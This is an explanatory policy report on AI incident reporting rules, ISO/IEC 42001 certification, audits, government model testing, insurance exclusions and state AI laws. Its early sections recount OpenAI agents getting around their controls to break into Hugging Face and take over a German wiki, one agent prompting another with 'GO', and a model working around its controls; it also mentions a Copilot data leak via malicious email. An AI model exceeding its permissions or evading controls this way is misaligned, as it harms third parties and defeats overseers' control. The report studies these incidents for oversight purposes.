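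The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Under Commitment 9, signatories must track, document, report and correct serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission accepts the code as a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The code allows two days for an initial report on serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If the problem continues, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose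 AI models*.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One gap is that the Act's reporting duty begins when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also copied private data. A break-in carried out entirely by an unreleased model would be harder to bring under the Act, although act legal says that the code's commitments cover a model's whole life.

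Under the federal definition, the break-in was clearly a control incident. OpenAI had told its agents to hack a practice target, but they got around its controls to break into Hugging Face. One agent hesitated until another posted "GO", but the action was still uninstructed because the second agent was not the operator and probably not an adversary either. The unauthorised internet access in May would already have been at least a near miss, and arguably a control incident.

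The table counts each deadline from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach.

| Rules | Time to report | Last day | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 4 August | No, according to state officials |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 23 July | Probably not, since the definition is the same |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July | Yes, if the breach counts as serious |
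| Federal practices | Voluntary | – | Yes |

Hugging Face announced the breach four days before any of these reporting periods would have begun. A shorter deadline would not have helped the company, but a report on the near miss in May might have.

### The wiki, and OpenAI's own rules

On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found about 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. It said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting misaligned behaviour and promised a framework within weeks. Reuters had reported that the company's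 leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

OpenAI already had a procedure for critical safety incidents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers detection and triage, investigation and external reporting. But a wiki full of agents' notes may show that the company's controls don't work even if nobody is injured. The September promise was to set rules for that kind of behaviour. A developer has logs that the AI Incident Database lacks, so it doesn't have to wait for a journalist to notice a problem. It also chooses its own reporting threshold, unless it adopts an existing one. The federal definition of a near miss would be an obvious choice, because it doesn't depend on how much damage an agent did.

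The wiki didn't fit neatly into the EU code's categories either, but OpenAI eventually filed a report on it with the Commission. It did not file one for another incident, "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. The article adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be.

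In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the EU's enforcement of its AI rules. By late November, the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Should companies have to report more?

GovAI, a research organisation, wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on which data companies must keep, and a trial of safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, and someone would check that they made the fixes.

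The case for reporting near misses is strong, since the events in May foreshadowed those in July. But an agent might test the limits of its sandbox thousands of times in a training run, and a regulator that received a report each time would soon stop reading them. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit periodic, aggregated reports on less urgent events. In an emergency, a company could send a brief notice first and the details once it has contained the problem.

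*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes another way to define an incident. Before releasing a system, a developer would argue in writing that it doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would be an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to notify the government. This definition would cover surprising events that harmed nobody. However, developers would have an incentive to make vague claims, and a model used only inside the company might never have such a document.

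METR's work at OpenAI is a precedent for independent investigation, but it also shows the limits of investigating by invitation. The researchers spent six days on the premises. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact anything that wasn't public. The earlier training incidents and the company's own response were out of scope, so the investigation could not establish why the warning in May led to no action. The main source on that is OpenAI's own account. The researchers took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. They also admitted they worried that a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They said this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

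An investigator with legal powers wouldn't need to worry about being invited back. But according to The Decoder, METR says a thorough inquiry, covering the training that led to the behaviour, could take weeks or months. It suggests a narrower inquiry to publish basic facts sooner.

Companies have good reason to fear liability. In November California sued OpenAI over the break-in, and an incident report gives plaintiffs evidence of what a company knew and when. A safe harbour could keep a prompt report from being used against the company that filed it. If it also protected the conduct described in the report, a careless developer could escape responsibility by reporting the incident first.

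Deciding how much of a report to keep secret is harder. A report may contain trade secrets or describe a flaw that other companies haven't fixed, which is a reason to delay publishing the technical details. But Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict agencies from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI. If a report stays in one state office, hardly anyone learns from the work the company put into it.

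### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

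The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over handling the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports. NASA's analysts read each one, contact the person who filed it if they need more detail, and remove anything that would identify that person. They then send alerts about urgent hazards and add many of the reports to a public database.

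The FAA waives a fine or licence suspension only if the person filed a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and involved neither a crime nor an accident, and the person had no violation in the previous five years. Accidents go to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them without needing anyone's consent. Aviation has both the safe harbour and the independent investigations that GovAI proposes, but applies them to different events.

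NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This is good evidence that people will admit mistakes in large numbers to someone who can't punish them. The effect on crashes is harder to isolate. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but airlines also got better engines, collision-warning systems and training.

Copying NASA's system for AI would be difficult because there are few leading developers. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but anyone in the industry would recognise the company behind a report about 1,200 agents sharing a message board. Anonymity might work better for employees than for companies. An engineer who saw the first messages in May could have told a neutral body without waiting for a manager to decide whether they mattered. That body would still have to get the warning to someone at OpenAI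 who could act on it, and it might have to name the company to warn others.

### Why a count is not a rate

NASA's aviation safety reporting programme received around 400 reports a month in its early years and now gets more than 8,000. Reports increased because more people fly planes, more of them know about the programme, and filing is easier, not because flying became 20 times more dangerous. NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how often a problem occurs.

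The number of reports depends on four things:

reports = uses × rate of harm × share detected × share reported

Suppose AI agents carry out 10 million tasks in one year and cause harm in one task in 10,000, or 1,000 times. If companies detect 10% of these events and report half of those, the regulator receives 50 reports. The next year agents carry out 100 million tasks, and the rate of harm halves to one in 20,000, which makes 5,000 harmful events. Better monitoring means companies now detect 40% of them. If they still report half of what they detect, the regulator receives 1,000 reports, 20 times as many as the year before, even though each task is half as likely to cause harm.

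Counts based on news stories also rise and fall with journalists' interest. What counts as one incident can be arbitrary. The wiki episode could be counted as one incident or as 17,000 unauthorised posts, and the break-in as one attack or as 700 agents each exceeding their instructions.

From 2027, California will publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents reported to it. A low number could mean that the models are safe, that companies aren't looking for incidents, or that the reporting threshold is too high. By the state's own reading, the Hugging Face break-in would not be counted.

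To estimate how often incidents occur, a regulator would need to know how many tasks agents had carried out and what share of them the company had monitored. The figure for how often Mythos 5.1 worked around its controls at least has a denominator, the number of completions Anthropic monitored. Companies could report such figures regularly, using the same definition, and let an outsider check a sample of the logs.

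## Certification, audits and outside testing

AI companies' figures about their own incidents are more credible if an outsider has checked them. Certifiers already examine how companies manage their AI, and government institutes and private evaluators test the models. From 2028, Illinois will also require annual audits of the largest developers. These checks differ in what the outsider can see, who pays and who decides what the public learns.

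### Who certifies the certifier

ISO publishes ISO/IEC 42001 but doesn't certify anyone. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which sends auditors. An accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in Britain, checks that the certification body is competent, partly by watching its auditors at work. Accreditation bodies also review each other, so that a buyer in Tokyo can rely on a certificate issued in Florida. A certification body without accreditation can still sell certificates, so a careful buyer checks a certificate for the accreditation body's mark.

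Certifiers of all management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. In July 2025, ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for certifying AI management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that this is a new market and that auditors need specific competence criteria. An experienced factory auditor, for example, may not know what to ask about training data. Although IEC (2025) classes certification as a third-party activity, meaning that the certifier should be independent of the company being certified and have no interest in using its products, the company pays the certifier's fee.

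Certification has four steps:

1. The company writes a scope statement, naming the products and activities the certificate will cover, and lists the controls it has chosen.
2. In the first stage of the audit, the auditors read the documents and judge whether the company is ready.
3. In the second stage, they interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents say. The company has to correct any major failure before it gets the certificate.
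4. The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit, and the company needs a new full audit to renew.

Sampling keeps the cost of an audit down but misses some defects. If 15 of a company's 300 risk assessments were seriously defective, an auditor who picked ten at random would miss all 15 about 59% of the time.

### What one certificate covers

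In November 2024, eight months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a certificate from Schellman, an ANAB-accredited certifier. The certificate covered four services: Bedrock, through which customers use models from Anthropic, Meta and other developers; Q Business, an office assistant; Textract, which reads documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text.

A hospital that wants to summarise patients' notes with a model on Bedrock can learn from this certificate that somebody at AWS is responsible for the service's risks, that the company assesses how the service could affect people, and that auditors come back every year. The certificate doesn't show how often a given model leaves out an allergy, and its scope doesn't extend to the outside developers who trained many of the models. AWS could also add a more dangerous model and keep its certificate, as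 long as it followed its own process.

Other holders include Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM. Microsoft's certificate covers 365 Copilot, the product that researchers found in 2025 could leak company data after a malicious email. Nobody had asked the auditors to attack the product, so the flaw doesn't necessarily mean they did a bad job. IBM has described its Granite models as the first open models to receive the certification, but the certificate covers IBM's management of the models, not the models themselves.

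No reliable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates exists, because each certifier keeps its own records and no single register includes unaccredited certificates. A certificate doesn't establish compliance with the EU AI Act. European standards bodies have drafted a separate quality-management standard for the Act, EN 18286.

### Testing by governments

Government testers get much more access to the models. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take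 part, and some testing can happen in classified environments.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also submitted models to CAISI, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Meta, however, had not signed an agreement by 24 June, when Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was urging it to do so.

NIST did not say in its announcement who decides which results to publish. Most of the evaluations on a NIST list of the centre's work are of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, whose weights anyone can download. For an unreleased American model, the public usually has to rely on what the developer reports in its system card.

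On 2 June 2026, President Trump created another route to outside testing by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the NSA uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners. The government helps choose which partners get the model early. Nondisclosure terms protect the developer, and the order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

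The administration finished the detailed framework in August but planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it. The best account of its contents comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework excludes open models and covers closed ones with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the review, employees would have limited access to the model, which would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. Officials asked for versions as close as possible to the public release, which makes sense because results from an early version may not hold for the released one.

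The review is formally voluntary. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, calls the order a textbook case of soft law because companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group highly critical of the administration, points to two later cases in which the government limited access to AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch in July.

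Both events came before the framework was ready, and export controls use a separate legal power, so neither event shows how the review itself works. But developers will remember both when deciding whether to take part.

BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) makes the more basic objection that review, in which government and industry exchange information, differs from accountability, which usually also needs standards, transparency and independent evaluation. BBB National Programs has an interest in this argument because it promotes industry self-regulation, but the distinction is sound. For example, a secret test might stop a dangerous release, but a hospital comparing two models can't use the unpublished result.

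### Private evaluators

Private evaluators publish more, on terms they negotiate with each developer. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, with access to the model's reasoning and some internal information. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication.

| Check | What the outsider can see | Who pays | Who controls publication |
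|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Policies, records and staff, with no duty to test a model | The company | The company, which usually publishes only the certificate |
| CAISI agreements | Unreleased models, often with fewer safeguards | US government | Not publicly known |
| Executive Order 14409 | Covered models, for up to 30 days | US government | Not publicly known; nondisclosure terms apply |
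| METR's test of GPT-5 | The unreleased model, its reasoning and some internal information | METR, from donations | METR, with OpenAI's approval |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The developer | The developer must publish the report but can redact it |

### When the audited company pays

Companies pay the certifiers that audit them, so an auditor who reports serious problems may lose the client. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is meant to reduce this conflict of interest by forbidding certifiers to sell consultancy on the systems they certify, and an accreditation body can suspend a certifier that breaks the rules. But certifiers are themselves paying customers of the accreditation body.

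Who pays for an audit seems to affect its results. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at supplier factories and reported in 2016 that auditors found fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. Better factories might have been more willing to pay for their own audits, which would explain part of the difference.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat deals with that problem. Certain polluting plants there must hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Starting in 2009, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed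 several things together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Technicians went back to measure a random sample of the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%, so auditors missed at least 52 violators for every 100 plants. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked in both groups were more truthful under the new rules, which suggests that the problem was their incentives rather than their skill.

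Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Honest reports had consequences because the regulator could close a plant.

AI auditing has the same conflict of interest, but the remedy only partly carries over. A regulator could pay AI auditors from a central fund and assign them at random, provided there were enough competent ones to choose from. Repeating their measurements would be harder. In Gujarat, a second technician could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. A second team of AI testers would need the same confidential access, and could get a different result just by writing better prompts. The experiment also can't show which of the changes had the most effect, so a regulator that copied only the cheap ones might get much less benefit.

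### Did older certificates change performance?

ISO's management-system standards for quality (ISO 9001) and the environment (ISO 14001) have a longer record. They set no limits on defects or emissions either.

In a 2010 study of ISO 9001, David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted the standard were more likely to survive than similar companies that didn't, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. They were also more likely to report no injuries that qualified for compensation, but the researchers found no evidence that the cost of injuries fell. In a 2005 study of more than 3,000 US industrial sites, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that sites certified to ISO 14001 reduced their air pollution more than the others. They tried to account for the possibility that cleaner sites were more likely to seek certification,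 but they couldn't rule it out without random assignment.

Certified sites also differ a great deal from one another. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found in 2011 that sites that put ISO 14001 into daily practice performed better environmentally than sites that implemented it poorly. All of them held the same certificate, so a buyer could not have used it to tell them apart.

It is therefore reasonable to expect some benefit from ISO/IEC 42001, probably mostly among companies that take it seriously. This would be hard to test, because AI companies publish no figures on harm comparable to the emissions data that Potoski and Prakash used, which US sites already had to report.

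### The Illinois audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law otherwise generally follows those of California and New York.

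The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on risk management and disclosure, including the requirement to follow its own published safety framework. The auditor also assesses internal controls, such as whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations.

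Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. These rules are useful, but they leave out most of what the researchers changed in Gujarat. The developer still chooses the auditor and can pick a different one next year, and nobody rechecks a sample of the auditor's work. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may keep them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The state is entitled only to the redacted report, so it can't easily check whether the developer has hidden an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret.

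Finding independent auditors may be hard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the Illinois start date leaves roughly a year and a half to build the expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, concludes that California also needs a stronger evaluation sector to make its own law work. The report's contributor list shows how small the field is. Of its 18 writers and advisers, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports.

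The Illinois law requires "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any. In the United States the first phrase normally refers to the rules for auditing financial statements, which don't deal with dangerous AI capabilities. Auditors will probably have to combine several documents:

- **For planning the audit and gathering evidence:** ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than company accounts, or its American equivalents
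- **For internal controls:** ISO/IEC 42001, with ISO/IEC 42006 as a guide to what the auditors themselves should know
- **For the developer's test results:** NIST's guidance on benchmarks and statistics

None of these sets a limit on catastrophic risk, and the law leaves developers to define their own thresholds. An auditor can check whether a company kept a commitment to test every model's hacking ability before release and to delay any model above a stated score, but has very little to check if the company's framework commits it only to "appropriate safeguards".

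## How voluntary standards gain force through buyers, courts and state laws

A voluntary standard can bind a company without a statute like the one Illinois needed to make developers hire auditors. If a supplier promises in a contract to follow ISO/IEC 42001, ignoring the standard is a breach of contract, even though ISO and IEC have no power over the supplier. Insurers can refuse to cover a company's AI, and a jury can decide that the company was careless. Several US states also refer to AI standards in their laws.

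### What buyers ask for

The US government buys enough software to turn guidance into a condition of sale. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies, in memorandum M-26-04, to require companies that sell them language models to supply an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a way to report bad output. The main aim was to keep what the administration regards as ideological bias out of government AI. But as a result, a vendor may now need a model card, which began as a proposal in a research paper, to get a federal contract.

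The government can also test vendors' claims. NIST lists an agreement between its AI centre and the General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, to support evaluation when the government buys models for its USAi platform.

NIST's SP 800-171 lists cybersecurity requirements for companies that hold sensitive government information. NIST can't enforce them, but the Pentagon makes them a term of its contracts. In September 2025, Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 to settle claims that it had not met them.

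The NIST AI framework is harder to use this way because it contains no requirements. A clause that only requires the supplier to follow it gives the buyer little to enforce. A better clause would name the evidence the supplier must provide, such as error rates on the buyer's own cases, and what happens if the supplier doesn't deliver it.

Private companies do much the same. Microsoft has included AI requirements in its programme for checking suppliers since 2024, and it accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certification as proof from some suppliers of AI systems. A supplier that needs the certificate may then ask its own subcontractors for evidence, so the standard can affect companies that have never dealt with Microsoft. However, this depends on the buyer's bargaining power. A dental practice buying a chatbot, for example, normally has to accept the vendor's standard terms.

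### What insurers do in 2026

Insurers pay for accidents, so they have good reason to demand precautions. In the 1890s American fire insurers backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because faulty wiring was costing them money.

The closest AI equivalent is AIUC-1, a specification for AI agents from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Lovable became the first coding-agent platform certified under it, according to *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026). The certification comes with underwriting from the Lloyd's market, and Lovable is using the certification to win over corporate purchasing departments.

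Much of the recent activity has gone the other way. Ordinary business insurance policies used to cover many AI losses because they didn't mention AI, an arrangement lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it with "silent cyber" twenty years ago, when insurers found that they were covering hacking losses they had never priced. AI worries insurers partly because one error can repeat. In Lyons's example, a faulty vision system passes an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims at once.

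In January 2026 US insurers got standard wording to exclude such losses. It came from the Insurance Services Office, which shares the initials ISO with the standards body but has no connection to it. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three versions for commercial general liability policies, which cover a business when it injures someone or damages their property:

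| Form | What it excludes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and damage from products and completed work |

"Arising out of" is a broad phrase. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI only for one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer may be able to refuse the claim. Jergler's description of the forms mentions no exception for companies that follow a standard, so a contractor certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could lose the same cover as an uncertified one.

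Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level filing records for these exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. A year earlier there had been none. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had all filed to use the standard forms or their own versions. The title is too strong, because a filing lets an insurer use a form in one state but doesn't show how many customers have the exclusion in their policies. A lawyer Jergler interviewed said nobody would know how widely insurers were using the forms until policies came up for renewal.

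Other insurers see a chance to sell cover. In September the British insurer CFC followed its rival Beazley and added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy, according to *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026). Most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Brokers have to explain these gaps to angry clients, and the head of the broker Marsh warned in an interview that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

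Insurers are not yet doing much to spread AI standards. Before offering a discount for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, an insurer would want evidence that certified companies make fewer or smaller claims, and Lyons notes that there is little loss history to work from.

### What courts make of industry practice

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed storm warnings that led other tugs to take shelter. The tugs' owner pointed out that hardly any tug companies supplied radios, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a fair measure of reasonable care, but wrote that courts ultimately decide what is required and that, for some precautions, "even their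 universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

The case was about whether the tugs were seaworthy, but American courts have applied its reasoning to negligence generally. To win a negligence claim, an injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury through that failure. Either side can use a voluntary standard as evidence of what reasonable care required, but the standard doesn't settle the question.

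In a South Carolina case, a nine-year-old was hurt on a school's climbing bars, and the trial judge kept the jury from hearing about a federal agency's voluntary playground safety guidelines because the school district had never adopted them. The jury found for the district. In 2000 an appeals court ordered a new trial, calling evidence of industry standards "often highly probative when defining a standard of care." The NIST framework is also voluntary and also comes from a federal agency.

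A plaintiff who claims a product was defective may not need to prove carelessness. Most US courts still let the jury hear about industry standards, but a minority, including Pennsylvania's, don't. Complying with standards doesn't always prevent punitive damages. In 2008 the Tennessee Supreme Court upheld them against DaimlerChrysler after a minivan seat collapsed backwards and killed a baby. The company had followed industry standards, but it knew about the danger and failed to warn customers.

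No clear example has emerged of a court relying on the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 in an AI case. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, writes that courts are "already using" frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care, but cites no ruling that does. The cases Fryc cites on industry standards involve products and places such as cars, tyres, playgrounds and a cruise ship. Fryc also predicts that following NIST and ISO standards could be decisive in most strict liability cases about AI. This prediction is probably too strong, because in most states a jury that hears about a standard can give it little weight.

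Lawyers will very likely still try to have the NIST framework admitted as evidence. Its legal status is similar enough to that of the playground guidelines that a judge could reasonably admit both. Unlike the framework, though, the guidelines gave heights and distances that an expert could measure.

### What state laws do with standards

State legislatures have tried rewarding companies for following a framework, making them disclose how they use standards, and requiring them to adopt one.

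| Law | Role of standards | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, HB 149 | Part of a defence for companies that discover their own violations | In force since January 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | The largest developers must publish how they incorporate them | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Montana, SB 212 | Users of AI in critical infrastructure need a risk framework that considers them | Enacted in 2025 |
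| Colorado, SB 24-205 | Duty to adopt a recognised framework, plus a defence | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No duty to adopt a framework and no defence for doing so | Takes effect January 2027 |

**Texas.** Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a company isn't liable if it discovers its own violation through feedback from others, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. Only the internal review requires a framework. The company must substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI, which supplements the main NIST framework, or with another recognised framework. Commentators often describe the law more broadly, as a defence for any company that follows the NIST framework.

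The Texas law refers to the latest version of the NIST profile, so it is not tied to an old text, as the US rule on web accessibility is. But this also lets NIST, a federal institute, change the terms of a Texas defence without a vote in Texas. The law identifies the profile by its "Artificial Intelligence" title. If NIST renames the profile, as it is doing with the main framework, a company may have to argue that the new document still counts. A court would probably agree, since the law also accepts other recognised frameworks.

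California's SB 53 lets developers choose which standards to use. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer could presumably write that it uses very few, but it must comply with whatever it publishes and may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. If it promises to follow a particular NIST document, that promise becomes enforceable in California. This is a clever way to respect companies' judgement, but it may also encourage them to promise less.

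SB 53 can also give federal guidance direct legal force. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal guidance on incident reporting that is at least as strict as the state's own rules. A developer could then choose to follow that guidance instead of the state's rules, but would violate state law if it failed to comply. The federal practices for control incidents, published in October, probably wouldn't qualify because they leave reporting voluntary.

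New York's law similarly requires developers to disclose how they handle incorporating outside standards, according to Fryc.

Colorado's 2024 act went furthest. It would have required businesses that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to run a risk-management programme based on the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. It also offered a defence to companies that complied with such a framework. But the act never took effect. Legislators postponed it, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May (National Law Review, *Colorado's SB 26-189*, 2026).

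The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), gives people rights instead of prescribing a framework. A business must tell people when it uses automated technology to help make an important decision about them. If the outcome is bad for them, the business has 30 days to explain the technology's role, and they can ask for a human review. Developers must tell their business customers a system's intended uses, types of training data and known limitations. Model cards normally include much of this information, so the law keeps some of the content of voluntary practice but drops the references to frameworks. It also states that complying with it is no defence under any other law.

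### Can Washington override the states?

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a proposal to Congress to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress hasn't passed an override. Under the order, the proposal should exempt state laws on child safety and state purchasing, so states could still set AI requirements in their own contracts even if Congress adopted it.

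The pressure has had some effect. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler lists the order among the complications around Colorado's law, along with the lawsuit and the state attorney general's promise not to enforce the original act. On California's September deadline for signing bills, leading AI executives met Trump in Washington to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

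### One chatbot under three sets of rules

Suppose a company with $40 million in annual revenue runs a companion chatbot on a model rented from a larger developer. The company carefully follows the NIST framework and the generative AI profile. The chatbot encourages a 15-year-old to go without food for days, and the teenager ends up in hospital.

**Under Texas law**, the attorney general would have to show that the company developed or deployed the chatbot in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm. The company almost certainly had no such aim, so it wouldn't need the defence. Its NIST records would mainly be useful as evidence of its intent. The family can't sue under this law.

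California's SB 53 doesn't require the company to disclose its use of standards, because the company is too small and doesn't train its own model. Another California law, SB 1119, matters more. Signed in September 2026, it requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots and lets the family of a harmed child sue for violations, according to WilmerHale. A company can't meet the audit requirement by applying the NIST framework to itself, because the audit must be independent.

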